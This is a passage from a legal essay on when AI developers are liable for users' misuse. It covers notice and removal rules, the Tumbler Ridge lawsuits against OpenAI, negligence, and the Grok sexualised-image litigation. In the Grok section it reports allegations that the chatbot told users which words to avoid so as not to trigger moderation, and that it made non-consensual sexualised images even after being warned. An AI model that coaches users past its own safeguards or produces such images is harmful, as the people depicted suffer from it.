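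The judges largely sided with Redbubble on the law. According to Goldman's *Ninth Circuit Highlights the Messy Law of Contributory Trademark Infringement Online*, they held that wilful blindness requires awareness of specific infringers or instances of infringement. A marketplace that knows only that someone is infringing the plaintiff's trademarks has no duty to search. The court also said that genuine efforts to stop infringement could support a verdict for the marketplace even if they did not fully succeed.

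Redbubble still lost when the case went back to the trial judge, who ruled in 2024 that the jury could reasonably have found its efforts inadequate. The company had spent relatively little on moderation and had screened only a third of its products, although it recognised that many probably infringed someone's rights. That reasoning is close to a reasonable-care test, which is a different rule. A developer that relied on *Redbubble* and waited for letters before acting would be taking a risk.

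Other courts depart from *Tiffany* more openly. In *1-800 Contacts v. Lens.com* (2013), another federal appeals court said that a business need not know who the infringer is if it can stop the practice without affecting legitimate conduct. This exception would suit AI well. Suppose a developer finds that fraudsters are sharing a script that makes its model impersonate a particular bank. The developer can block that script for everyone without knowing who is using it, and honest customers will not be affected.

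Goldman's main complaint is that the judges never defined a valid notice. A brand owner might claim that a certain product always infringes, leaving the marketplace to find every copy. Or it might demand that the marketplace remove a seller after a single accusation. He would prefer a statute that specifies what a notice must contain, as copyright law has done since 1998.

### How notice and removal works

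Under the American copyright safe harbour, a copyright owner starts the procedure by sending a signed notice to the company that stores the user's files. The notice must identify the work and the infringing copy, give enough information to locate the copy, and state a good-faith belief that the use is unlawful. The sender must also declare, under penalty of perjury, that they have authority to act for the owner. The company must then promptly remove the copy and tell the user.

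The user may send a counter-notice, also under penalty of perjury, saying that the removal was a mistake. The company forwards it to the owner and restores the file after 10 to 14 business days, unless the owner has gone to court. Anyone who knowingly makes a serious false statement in either document can owe damages. The company need not monitor its service, but it loses its protection if it already knew of an infringement, or of facts that made one apparent, and left the file in place.

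The European Union applies a similar idea to all illegal content. Under the Digital Services Act of 2022, a hosting company is not liable for illegal content its users store if it does not know the content is illegal and acts quickly once it does. The company must provide an easy electronic form for reporting such content. The sender explains why the content is illegal, gives its exact location, and normally adds a name, an email address and a statement of good faith. A notice counts as knowledge only if a diligent company could see that the content is illegal without a detailed legal examination. The company must tell the sender what it decided, and if it removes or restricts anything, it must give the affected user reasons.

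Larger platforms must also let users appeal. After a warning, they must suspend people who frequently post manifestly illegal content, and they must stop processing complaints from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones. The Act forbids governments to impose a general duty to monitor, and companies that look for illegal content voluntarily and in good faith do not lose their protection just by looking. American law did not settle this as clearly for Anthropic in the *Concord* case, where publishers used the company's own guardrails as evidence of what it knew.

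A European marketplace can lose its protection from liability without receiving a notice. *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011) concerned sales of counterfeit cosmetics and of testers not meant for sale, and it interpreted an earlier EU law with much the same protection. The Court of Justice held that eBay could not claim the protection if it had played an active role, for example by promoting sellers' offers or helping to improve their presentation. Even a neutral operator would lose the protection, at least as a defence to a claim for damages, if it failed to act after learning of facts from which "a diligent economic operator" should have recognised the illegality. It could learn those facts from its own investigations or from complaints. An imprecise complaint would not automatically amount to knowledge, but a court could take it into account.

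Neither procedure fits AI exactly, because both concern material that a user has stored, whereas a model generates its answer on request. By the time anyone complains about a phone call, there is nothing left to take down, so the useful remedy is to stop serving the caller.

### Trademark law after *Cox*

After *Cox*, knowledge alone is no longer enough for contributory liability in copyright, and the same may become true in trademark law. Thomas did not mention *Inwood*, but Bernstein and his colleagues think his reasoning probably applies to it. In both fields, judges took the rules on secondary liability from tort law and worry about burdening intermediaries. In *Sony*, the Supreme Court described contributory liability as narrower in trademark than in copyright, but since *Cox* it has been broader, because brand owners can still rely on knowledge alone and copyright owners cannot.

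These are good reasons for the Supreme Court to reconsider *Inwood*, but lower courts have to follow it until then. In July 2026 a federal judge in Washington dismissed a trademark claim against a commercial landlord without deciding whether *Cox* applied, according to The Trademark Reporter. Even a narrower *Inwood* might still make some suppliers liable, since the *Sony* footnote describes a supplier as liable for serving "a particular merchant whom it knew" to be mislabelling goods. On that reading, "reason to know" would no longer be enough for liability, and perhaps wilful blindness wouldn't be either, but a company that ignored a precise and credible letter about a merchant could still be liable.

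Knowledge may matter even in copyright. In *Grecco v. Twitter*, a photographer's lawsuit, a trial court declined to apply *Cox* to protect a platform that had allegedly done nothing about infringement. Bernstein and his colleagues describe a cautious reading of *Cox* under which knowing of specific infringers and doing nothing at all could sometimes amount to inducement. If other judges accept that reading, a company that ignores every complaint might be liable where one that sends weak warnings is not. However, the ruling does not bind other courts, and it is in tension with *Hikma*, in which the Supreme Court said that inducement requires affirmative steps.

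### A notice about an AI account

A complaint about a marketplace points to a listing that anyone can look up, but someone reporting misuse of a model usually can't identify the account responsible. The bank in the example happened to know the fraudster's account. More often, a bank would know only that a synthetic voice had called a customer from a certain number at a certain time. Like Tiffany's test purchases, such a report shows that there is a problem without identifying who is causing it.

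A workable rule could require the sender to provide what a victim can realistically find out: when the incident happened, the phone number or email address involved, a recording or copy of the output, any company or account name, and the reasons for thinking it unlawful. The sender would also give a name and contact details. If the developer could find the account by a modest search of its records, it would be fair to treat the notice as specific. If it would have to search every conversation on its service, the notice would give it only general knowledge. Bernstein and his colleagues advise brand owners to request a particular remedy and to write again about the same seller if nothing happens, and a bank would do well to follow that advice.

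Developers also learn about misusers from their own systems. *Inwood* covers anything a supplier knows, whatever the source, so an employee's report that an account is committing fraud should count as much as a letter from a bank. This gives developers a reason not to look for misuse. The doctrine of wilful blindness only partly removes that reason, because under *Redbubble* a company must have taken deliberate steps to avoid learning the facts, and a developer that never built a detection system might escape liability.

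The developer's duty then depends on how serious the misuse is and how sure the developer is of it. It can refuse a request, suspend an account or report the user to the police. eBay warned sellers who seemed mostly legitimate and suspended those who came only to sell fakes. Developers could similarly warn a user who makes one doubtful request and suspend one who repeatedly impersonates banks. *Inwood* requires a supplier only to stop supplying, not to report anyone to the police. A mistaken report would have heavy consequences for the user.

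Banned users can come back under another name. *Inwood* concerns a customer whom the supplier knows to be infringing, rather than an account, so a developer that recognised a returning fraudster should have to cut him off again. If it did not recognise him, it would be liable only if it had reason to know, for instance because its own systems had matched the two accounts and nobody acted. European law goes further. *L'Oréal* held that national judges must be able to order a marketplace to prevent further infringements of the same kind by the same seller, though not to monitor everyone.

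### The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits

The most prominent litigation over what a developer knew about one user comes from Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old who had used ChatGPT killed eight people there, six of them at a school, and then herself.

Sixteen days after the shooting, OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had detected the shooter's account and passed it to human reviewers (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI closed the account in June 2025 for breaking its rules, but did not tell the police because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning" of violence. After the shooter's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, which its system for detecting returning users had missed. O'Leary added that under its revised criteria OpenAI would now refer the first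 account to the police. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police (Fortune, 2026).

According to McIntyre's *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuit* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that two OpenAI employees who reviewed the account believed the user posed a credible threat of serious harm and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. British Columbia, which sued in September, alleges that the company's leadership rejected that recommendation, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. No court has decided whether either allegation is true.

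OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia because the witnesses are there and the cases concern the province's policing, mental-health care and gun laws. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) describes dozens of such motions in September. The individual plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who had reviewed the account worked in California. In November OpenAI and Altman asked the federal court in California to dismiss all 41 lawsuits, arguing more broadly that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots and that they had no duty to warn the police.

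On 3 December 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT be released on 8 December, except for material about weapons and explosives. CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) quotes her as calling the chatbot's responses to a self-described minor with mental-health problems "a central issue in these cases". The order does not decide whether OpenAI is liable, and as of 5 December no ruling on the motions to dismiss had been reported.

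The main claim in these lawsuits goes beyond the knowledge rule. OpenAI stopped supplying the account it had reviewed. Under *Inwood* that would normally have been enough, much as eBay satisfied the court by removing the listings that Tiffany reported. The plaintiffs say OpenAI should also have warned the police, but American law does not usually require a business to protect strangers from its customers.

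One plaintiff, Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, relies on an exception. California requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten, and Stacey argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI answers that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. Another weakness in the comparison is that the therapist's duty applies only when a patient makes a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. Whether the shooter made such a threat to ChatGPT before June 2025 may matter more than whether the chatbot resembled a therapist.

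A legislature could settle the question by creating a duty to report. The Digital Services Act already requires hosting companies to inform the authorities promptly when information makes them suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. Such a duty has drawbacks for other users. Osman (2026) reports in *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* that, after the shooting, Canada's AI minister asked OpenAI to reassess every message it had flagged in the past year and consider whether to refer it to the police. Many of those messages presumably came from people who were never going to hurt anyone.

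The second account is closer to the *Inwood* rule. If OpenAI had reason to know that the banned user was back, it was again serving someone it had decided not to serve. Its admission that the detection system missed her suggests it did not know. The plaintiffs would need evidence that someone ignored a match, or they would have to argue that the system should have been better, which is a negligence claim. Even a proven match would leave a difficulty, because a trademark owner complains of someone who is already infringing, whereas OpenAI's reviewers had to predict what a user might do outside the chat.

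### For and against waiting for notice

The strongest argument for the knowledge rule is that a company knows what it has to do before it can be liable. A developer doesn't have to guess which of its millions of users is a fraudster or how much safety spending a jury will later consider reasonable. It has to read its mail, check its records and act. This takes much less work than inspecting everything, and honest users keep the full service. The rule is also fair, because a business that keeps taking a customer's money after a credible warning about that customer has made a choice, while one that merely knows crime exists has not. The rule also makes use of what outsiders know best, such as Tiffany's ability to recognise its own silver or a bank's ability to recognise an attempt to rob its customers.

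The rule also avoids the free speech problem in *Smith v. California*, because it does not hold a company liable for misuse it had no reason to know about.

One objection is that notice usually comes after someone has been harmed. That was tolerable on eBay, where a listing might stay up for days and a prompt report could prevent the sale. But a fraudster with a voice model can call hundreds of people in an afternoon, and the first victim may not realise what happened until the money has gone. The rule therefore protects only the same person's later victims. It helps least against the most harmful attacks, which need to succeed only once, because notice after the attack comes too late.

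It also puts the work of policing on victims. Fashion designers who supported Tiffany complained that brands would have to watch eBay "24 hours a day, and 365 days a year", at a cost most could not afford. The judges replied that eBay already had a business reason to remove fakes, since cheated buyers complained and might stop using the site. In the last six weeks of 2004, 125 buyers complained to eBay about Tiffany items. That reply is much weaker for AI, because the pensioner has never dealt with the developer, and the developer would lose a customer by acting against the fraudster.

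Notices are not enough to prevent the first harm. Defenders of a knowledge rule concede this if they reply that regulators can also require precautions in advance. False and careless notices are another problem, because a developer that fears liability may suspend innocent users rather than investigate.

### The bank's letter

If a court extended the *Inwood* rule from trademarks to fraud, the pensioner would have a strong claim, because the developer kept serving the fraudster's account for a month after the bank had named it. The developer could correctly say that one accusation is not proof, but it had the records to check and apparently didn't look. Even if judges narrowed the test to actual knowledge after *Cox*, the pensioner could argue that a credible letter from a bank, confirmed by the developer's logs, was enough.

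The developer's best defence would be that it could not remove the fraudster on its own without also cutting off the small company's honest customers. That excuses it from cutting everyone off on the first day, but not for doing nothing, because it could have forwarded the letter, asked the small company to suspend the account, and set a deadline. If it had done so and received a believable assurance that the account was closed, it would probably have met its obligation, even if the fraudster then returned under a name that neither company recognised.

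The developer could also argue that a suspended fraudster would have used a different model, so the pensioner would have lost her money anyway. That is possible, but a court might be reluctant to accept the argument from a developer that never tried suspending the fraudster.

Without the letter, she loses because the developer would have had only general knowledge of misuse. She also loses in the open-weight variant, even with the letter, because the developer no longer supplies anything it could withhold. The bank would have done better to write to the small company, which could close the account.

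## The view that developers must take reasonable precautions against common misuse

Under the knowledge rule, the pensioner loses without the bank's letter, and most victims will have no such letter. On a third view, a developer that knows fraudsters commonly use its voice model to impersonate banks must take reasonable precautions against that kind of fraud, even if it cannot identify any particular fraudster. If it doesn't, it owes compensation to the people those precautions would have protected, with or without a letter.

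American law offers two ways to require reasonable precautions against common misuse. In trademark cases about physical markets, judges broadened the concept of knowledge to cover operators who ignored obvious crime. Negligence law is more direct because liability depends on whether the company was careless.

### Flea markets and a discount mall

In the summer of 1989, investigators working for Hard Rock Cafe found a vendor selling T-shirts with its logo for $3 at two flea markets near Chicago. Genuine shirts cost more than $14, and only the company's restaurants sold them. Concession Services, which owned the markets, rented space to vendors and charged shoppers 75 cents to enter. One of its managers walked around about five times a day checking for problems, but he kept no record of vendors' names. He never asked them whether their goods were fake because he was sure they would lie.

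The trial judge in *Hard Rock Café Licensing Corp. v. Concession Services* held that the flea market's owner had to take "reasonable precautions" against counterfeits and had not done so. The appeals court rejected that reasoning in 1992. Judge Cudahy wrote that a flea market can be liable if it knows or has reason to know that a vendor is infringing, but that it has "no affirmative duty to take precautions" or to look for facts it lacks. The court sent the case back for the trial judge to decide whether the manager had been wilfully blind.

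*Fonovisa v. Cherry Auction* (1996) started from the same rule, but the facts were much worse for the operator. Cherry Auction ran a swap meet, a kind of flea market, in Fresno, California. It rented booths by the day, supplied parking and advertising, and could exclude any vendor for any reason. According to the complaint, a sheriff's raid in 1991 seized more than 38,000 counterfeit recordings, and a year later vendors were still selling them. The trial judge dismissed the case, but the Ninth Circuit revived it. It held that a swap meet cannot ignore blatant trademark infringement by its vendors, and it allowed a contributory copyright claim too, because the booths, parking and advertising helped the trade reach that scale. (It also allowed a claim for vicarious liability.)

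Later damages awards were larger. McKeague's opinion in *Coach, Inc. v. Goodfellow* (2013) concerned a Memphis flea market that sold counterfeit handbags. The trial judge thought the operator's liability so clear that he left only the damages to the jury. The jury set them at $5,040,000, and the appeals court upheld the result.

Judge Pryor's opinion in *Luxottica Group v. Airport Mini Mall* (2019) gives the fullest account of what an operator should have done. The owners of a discount mall near Atlanta rented 120 to 130 booths to small vendors, some of whom sold fake Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses. Police raided the mall three times. One raid lasted more than 14 hours and filled a tractor-trailer with seized goods. Luxottica, which owns both brands, sent two letters, the second of which named particular booths. The mall's property manager visited those booths but did not try to find out whether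 the glasses were fake. On their lawyer's advice, the owners decided to act against a vendor only if a court convicted him, and they renewed the leases of several who had been arrested. The jury awarded Luxottica $1.9 million.

On appeal, the owners relied on *Tiffany v. eBay* and argued that Luxottica had to tell them which vendors were selling fakes. The court replied that an operator can find this out in other ways, including by looking at the goods. Genuine Ray-Bans sold for $140 to $220, while the fakes sold for $15 or $20. A jury could find that a reasonable landlord who received the letters would have quickly looked over the booths, and that doing so for 130 booths was not too burdensome.

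The court assumed that the law might require specific knowledge, and held that the jury could find that the operator had it because a walk round the mall would have revealed the sellers. This left the requirement in place, but the practical effect is large, because a general warning now obliges the operator to do any easy checking that would give it specific knowledge. In 2021 a trial court in California went further in *Atari v. Redbubble*, saying that a business could be liable with only general knowledge of infringement if it failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it.

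The judges in *Luxottica* distinguished the mall from eBay by how much work it would take to look for counterfeits. An AI developer has far more conversations to check than the mall had booths, but software can search them for a known fraud script. The more distinctive the misuse, the more the search resembles a walk round the mall rather than an inspection of eBay's 100 million listings.

These cases are now weaker precedents. The Ninth Circuit had already required specific knowledge in *Redbubble* (2023), and *Cox* later held that in copyright even specific knowledge is not enough. The copyright half of *Fonovisa* is very unlikely to survive *Cox*, since providing parking does not encourage anyone to copy music and a booth has plenty of lawful uses. The trademark cases remain, but they will be more vulnerable than *Tiffany* if the Supreme Court reconsiders them. Justices who would not infer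 intent from 163,000 notices about particular connections are unlikely to infer it from a general awareness of crime.

### Checking before publication in the EU

European law has moved the other way, at least for intimate personal information. In 2018 someone posted an advertisement on a Romanian classified-ads site run by Russmedia. It falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, which would satisfy a rule requiring removal only after notice, but other sites had already copied it.

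The EU's Court of Justice ruled in December 2025 that this was not enough. Because Russmedia helped decide how and why the site published personal data, data-protection law made it and the advertiser jointly responsible for those data. Before publication, Russmedia had to identify advertisements containing sensitive data, such as information about a person's sex life, and check whether the advertiser was the person described. If not, it had to refuse the advertisement unless the advertiser could show that the person had explicitly agreed or that another legal exception applied. It also had to take security measures against copying. The safe harbour for hosting companies did not exempt it from these duties.

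*Russmedia* is a judgment about data protection, not a general rule for marketplaces, and it would not help someone who bought a fake handbag. But the court rejected the assumption behind notice and removal, that an operator may publish first and wait for complaints. The facts show why, since removing the advertisement after an hour could not undo the harm. The judgment also burdens sites, which can find sensitive advertisements only by screening every advertisement and may have to stop allowing anonymous posts.

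### How negligence works

Negligence requires that the defendant owed the victim a duty of care, that the defendant breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm is of a kind the law compensates. Choi (2024), in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, examines each requirement for companies that build AI.

*Duty* is usually easy to establish, because modern courts say that everyone must avoid creating unreasonable risks to others. It is harder to establish when a third party commits a crime, because a business generally has no duty to prevent a stranger from doing so. Choi notes exceptions, such as when the business has custody of the wrongdoer or has actively increased the danger. A developer would argue that the fraudster is a stranger, but the victim would answer that she is complaining about the developer's own act of running a machine that telephoned her.

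Courts also refuse to recognise a duty when they fear that liability would have no limit. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that gun makers did not owe shooting victims a duty to market and distribute their guns carefully. The court reasoned that the makers were too far removed from the shooters, and that the duty might have extended to nearly everyone shot with an illegal handgun. A developer with a billion users would make the same argument.

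The best-known test for *breach* comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while the man who should have been on board was away. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on three things: the burden of the precaution (B), the probability of harm without it (P), and the size of the harm if it happened (L). Leaving the precaution out is negligent if

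B < P × L

A precaution seldom removes the whole risk, so its cost should be compared with the harm it would prevent. Suppose a voice model makes 10 million calls a month, and one call in 100,000 cheats somebody out of $20,000. That is 100 victims and $2 million a month. A filter that stops half of these frauds saves $1 million. If it costs $300,000 to run and blocks 5,000 honest calls worth $20 each, its total cost is $400,000, and a developer that does without it is careless. The total rises to $1.3 million if the filter blocks 50,000 honest calls, and the developer may then reasonably leave it out.

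These numbers are invented, but they show why the test suits a business that knows only that misuse is common. That general knowledge helps the business estimate P. Tiffany's test purchases could not identify which sellers were crooked, but they gave eBay some evidence of how often buyers were being cheated, which a company needs to know when it decides how much to spend on prevention. The numbers also show that the lost business of honest users belongs in B, although a jury that has just met the victim may overlook it.

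To prove *causation*, the victim must show that she would have escaped the harm if the developer had taken the precaution, which is difficult if the filter would have missed this particular call. She must also show that the carelessness and the harm are closely enough linked. A later crime can break that link if nobody could have foreseen it, but normally does not if the precaution was meant to prevent that kind of crime. For example, if a hotel hands out room keys without asking for names and a burglar uses one, the burglary does not break the link between the hotel's carelessness and the guest's loss.

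Choi expects developers to argue that malicious prompts are unforeseeable. He doubts this argument because courts have sometimes treated even hijackers as a foreseeable danger. He thinks it is stronger when somebody else has retrained the model and it now behaves quite differently. He gives little weight to the idea that the model is an independent actor that breaks the chain of causation, because a company that releases something volatile without proper controls is responsible for releasing it.

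The last part is *injury*. Courts readily compensate people for bodily injury and damaged property, but they often dismiss negligence claims for purely financial loss, partly because such losses spread so widely that liability might have no limit. Choi notes exceptions, for instance in lawsuits over data breaches, and adds that a minority of courts are more generous. Victims of fraud would need one of these exceptions, unlike people injured by weapons built with a model's help.

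### Proposals for AI

Choi wants negligence law to focus on what people at the company did. He thinks rules about a model's technical features let engineers distance themselves from the harm it does. Under his approach, a court would ask how carefully they designed, tested and maintained it. Every developer would have to know what a reasonably prudent developer knows, so a hobbyist could not plead ignorance of a common technique. Nobody would have to adopt the latest research, however.

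Choi also considers a more lenient alternative, judging AI developers as courts judge doctors. A doctor who follows an established school of practice is not negligent even if other doctors disagree with it. Choi suspects that this customary standard suits a field whose methods are still changing. Developers could still be held liable for plainly unacceptable practices, and experts would have to explain the industry's customs in court. The weakness of this standard is that it shields developers from liability when the whole industry is careless.

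Another proposal borrows from product liability, under which a manufacturer can be liable for a dangerous design if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. In 2007 the copyright scholars Peter Menell and David Nimmer argued that the Supreme Court should have used this test in *Sony*, the video recorder case. A court would ask whether the alternative was feasible when the company made the product, and whether the reduction in harm outweighed the loss of usefulness. They thought Sony would still have won, because the changes available at the time would have spoiled the recorder for honest owners without helping copyright owners much.

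A 2025 adaptation for generative AI adds the company's processes to the comparison. A developer that hosts its model can change it every week, so a court would consider whether the developer had attacked its model before release to find weaknesses, filtered prompts and outputs, and cut off repeat offenders. It might also ask whether the company let outside researchers test the model. The standard would rise as better safeguards became available.

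The attraction of this view is that the victim must identify a specific precaution, such as a filter, and show that it existed and what it would have cost. However, companies might stop developing safeguards for fear of having to use them, a risk the 2025 proposal itself raises. That risk is probably small for fraud and fake nudes, where customers and regulators want safeguards anyway, and larger for copyright, where some customers would rather not have them. Applying this view to copyright would now require an Act of Congress, since *Cox* leaves no room for liability based on a missing precaution.

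### Grok's sexualised images

The clearest test so far of what a developer should have prevented involves Grok, the AI model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and has since renamed it SpaceX Super Intelligence. In late 2025 the social network X, which belongs to the same group, built Grok's image editor into its service. A user could take a photograph a stranger had posted, tell Grok to undress the person in it, and publish the result on X.

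Estimates of the number of sexualised images vary. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put it at about 3 million in 11 days, or about 11,400 an hour, including about 23,000 images that appeared to show children. It extrapolated from a random sample of 20,000 images out of some 4.6 million, so each image in the sample stands for 230. The figure for children therefore rests on roughly 100 images, and chance alone could move it by about a fifth in either direction. A separate analysis, which the Illinois Attorney General's Office cites in *Attorney General Raoul Demands Action from xAI* (2026), counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive images an hour over a single day.

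The two figures are reasonably close, given that they cover different days and use different definitions. Neither measures how many images were unlawful. "Sexualised" included people in swimwear, and the Center did not examine the prompts, so it could not tell how many pictures began as photographs of real people who had not consented. But even if only one in a hundred did, that would be 30,000 images in under two weeks.

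xAI's first changes did not end the problem. In January, Grok began telling users that image generation was for paying subscribers only. In mid-January, xAI said it had restricted image editing and blocked pictures of real people in revealing clothing "where it's illegal". Claims Journal's *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, adds that when Reuters tested Grok again in February, it still produced sexualised images of people, even when the user warned that the people shown had not consented.

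More than a dozen lawsuits by individuals, including proposed class actions, accuse the company of letting Grok make such images of them as adults or as minors. On 23 November 2026 Virginia and Oregon became the first states to sue. Several of their allegations would matter in a negligence case. Virginia says its investigators found Grok's moderation inconsistent, and that the chatbot told users which words to avoid so as not to trigger it. The Virginia Attorney General's Office, in *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, accuses the company of promoting its products as safe while failing to prevent the images. *Oregon Attorney General Rayfield and Virginia Attorney General Jay Jones Hold Grok* (Duncan, 2026) quotes Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, as saying that the company "knowingly designed a product without the obviously necessary safeguards". Both states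 object that the company promoted a "spicy mode" for sexual content.

The states are suing under consumer-protection laws, however, not for negligence. Most of their claims are that the company misled people about its safeguards, and these are closer to Tiffany's false-advertising claim against eBay than to a claim for breach of a duty of care. But Oregon also argues, according to *Two states are suing Musk's AI companies over Grok's image generation* (Popular AI, 2026), that offering the tool without adequate safeguards was itself an unconscionable trade practice. If a court accepts that argument, Oregon will have something very like a duty to take precautions, enforced with penalties of up to $25,000 for each wilful violation.

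The company blames the users. In a statement quoted in Silverman (2026), *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, it says that they broke its terms of service and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards", and that it acted promptly to tighten those safeguards. It is also suing at least two people it accuses of misusing Grok. No court has yet ruled on the states' allegations.

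In negligence terms, the statement is an argument about causation. It would be a good argument for the first few images, but it weakens as the number grows, because once users have got round a safeguard many thousands of times, the next attempt is highly foreseeable. The statement is also hard to reconcile with Reuters' finding, because a user who tells Grok that the subject has not consented isn't circumventing anything.

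The burden of prevention also looks low. A developer can easily recognize a request to undress the woman in a photograph, whereas it cannot easily tell a fraudster's phone script from a bank's. Refusing all such requests would prevent a few adults from editing pictures of themselves in this way. A company that wanted to keep those customers could check that the user is the person in the photograph, much the same check that *Russmedia* requires of an advertising site.

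In May 2026 Minnesota's legislature voted 197 to 1 to ban services that generate nude images of real people, rather than leave the question to juries. MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* puts the fines at $500,000 per violation. xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it infringed free speech.

On 4 September Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law while the case continues, so it remains in force. The passages quoted in *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) give two reasons. The judge found that the balance of harms tipped "steeply in favor of the State", and xAI did not dispute the State's interest in curbing the images. He also reasoned that xAI would not have waited nearly three months to sue if it had really feared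 irreparable harm. He called the constitutional questions complex and left them for later, so the law's validity is still undecided. xAI has given notice that it will seek review from the appeals court.

A statute like this can also help victims in ordinary lawsuits. Choi explains that courts may treat the breach of a safety law as negligence in itself, just as they can find a driver who ran a red light negligent without asking what a reasonable driver would have done. The statute also gives developers certainty. xAI told the court that it would suspend features for Minnesota users rather than risk the fines, which shows that it could withdraw them and that a heavy enough penalty can make a company withdraw lawful features along with unlawful ones.

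### What counts as reasonable

The Grok case shows why someone would want this rule. The women in the photographs had no contract with xAI and could protect themselves only by never appearing online. Under a notice rule, each woman would have had to find her own picture, report it, and wait, while other users made more. One change to the model would have protected all of them before anybody complained. When prevention is that easy and the victims can do so little themselves, it is hard to justify letting the developer wait for complaints.

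The rule also requires more precautions when a model is more dangerous. The developer of a poetry generator needs to do very little, while the developer of a model that can imitate any voice from a short recording must do more. Unlike strict liability, the rule does not hold a careful company liable when a clever criminal gets around its precautions.

Most Grok-like cases will settle or end in statutes. In less obvious cases, nobody knows what the developer should do, such as whether it should check the identity of everyone who uses a voice model or block all calls that mention a bank account. A developer would find out only when a jury decided years later, with a ruined victim in the courtroom and none of the honest customers whom a stricter filter would have annoyed. A jury in another state might decide the opposite. Developers would probably respond by refusing anything that looks risky,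 and a small company might leave the market.

Experience with ordinary software supports this worry. Choi reports that decades of effort to define reasonable software development have failed, leaving rival camps and little evidence that any method is safer than the others. He also criticizes official guidance on AI. In its Risk Management Framework, the American standards agency NIST lists principles such as safety and fairness, but it leaves the thresholds to human judgement and acknowledges that there is no consensus on how to measure these qualities.

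There are three replies, of differing strength. The first is that the law has always coped with new technology in this way. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that their crews would have known about if they had had radio receivers. Few tug owners had bought receivers, but the court still held these owners liable because a receiver was cheap and the danger was plain. The ruling is reassuring for victims, but a developer may notice that the owners could not have known beforehand how the court would rule, and that following the rest of their industry was no defence.

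The second reply, which appeals to industry standards, is better. Choi is hopeful because commercial AI comes from a fairly small group of companies using similar methods, so they could plausibly agree on basic practice. Compliance with a good standard would be persuasive but not conclusive evidence of care. It may be easier to agree on the worst practices than on the best. In computer security, official bodies already publish lists of things no competent company should do, and a model that generates nude pictures from strangers' holiday photographs could go on such a list without much debate.

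A third way to judge whether a developer's precautions were reasonable is to use the safety frameworks in which the leading developers say what dangers they test for and how they will respond. A court could compare a company's conduct with its own promises and its competitors'. California tried in 2024 to impose an explicit duty of reasonable care on developers of the most powerful models, but the governor vetoed the bill. A narrower 2025 law requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. These frameworks deal mainly with catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, so they give little guidance on what a company should do about bank fraud. If courts treat a broken promise as carelessness, companies will also have a reason to promise less.

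The objection is therefore strong in the middle of the range but very weak at the edges. A sensible compromise would hold developers liable for leaving out precautions that most competitors already use or that obviously cost next to nothing, and leave harder choices to legislatures. This would leave some victims without a remedy, but a company's engineers could follow the rule.

### The pensioner without the letter

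The developer knew that fraud was common among its users, and bank impersonation is one of the most familiar kinds. It could have required the small company to verify its customers' identities, or made the assistant say at the start of every call that it was a machine. Better still, it could have blocked any call telling someone to move savings to a "safe account", which would seldom stop an honest customer. If competitors were already doing this, the pensioner would have good evidence of breach. She could prove breach without the bank's letter, but the letter strengthens her case because the developer then knew that the risk from one account was far above average.

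The victim would still have to show that the precaution would have prevented her loss. A filter for the phrase "safe account" would have caught a fraudster who used it, but if he had said "protected deposit" instead, the developer could argue that a reasonable filter would have let the call through. An announcement that the caller is a machine is a weaker basis for her claim, because many people now take calls from their bank's automated system.

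Her greatest difficulty is that she lost only money. Many courts would dismiss a negligence claim for $50,000 of purely financial loss without considering how good the filters were. She could argue that the reason for that rule, the fear of too many indirect claims, does not apply to her case because the fraud had one identifiable victim and a definite sum. Some judges would agree. A woman whom Grok had undressed in a picture might face a similar obstacle, since courts are often reluctant to compensate distress without physical injury, although privacy law may give her another claim.

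In the open-weight variant, the developer could take precautions only before it released the model. It could have trained the model to refuse bank scripts, but anyone, including the small company, could have removed that training. Only keeping the weights private was certain to work, and the burden of that precaution would include everything honest users gain from having the weights. A court is unlikely to find that a developer was careless to publish a voice model merely because some people would use it for fraud, particularly if similar models were already available. The pensioner would do better to sue the small company, which ran the assistant and could have installed the filter itself.

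## The view that control and profit are enough without fault

On a fourth view, a developer that controls the use of its model and makes money from that use should pay for the harm, however careful it was and whatever it knew. The pensioner could lose a negligence case because the developer's filter was good enough, or because nobody could show that a better one would have caught the call, but neither would defeat a claim on this view.

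American law can hold a business liable without fault in two ways, which require different proof. A business is vicariously liable for another person's wrong if it could supervise that person and profited from what they did. Under product liability, it answers for its own product if the product was defective.

### From the dance hall to Napster

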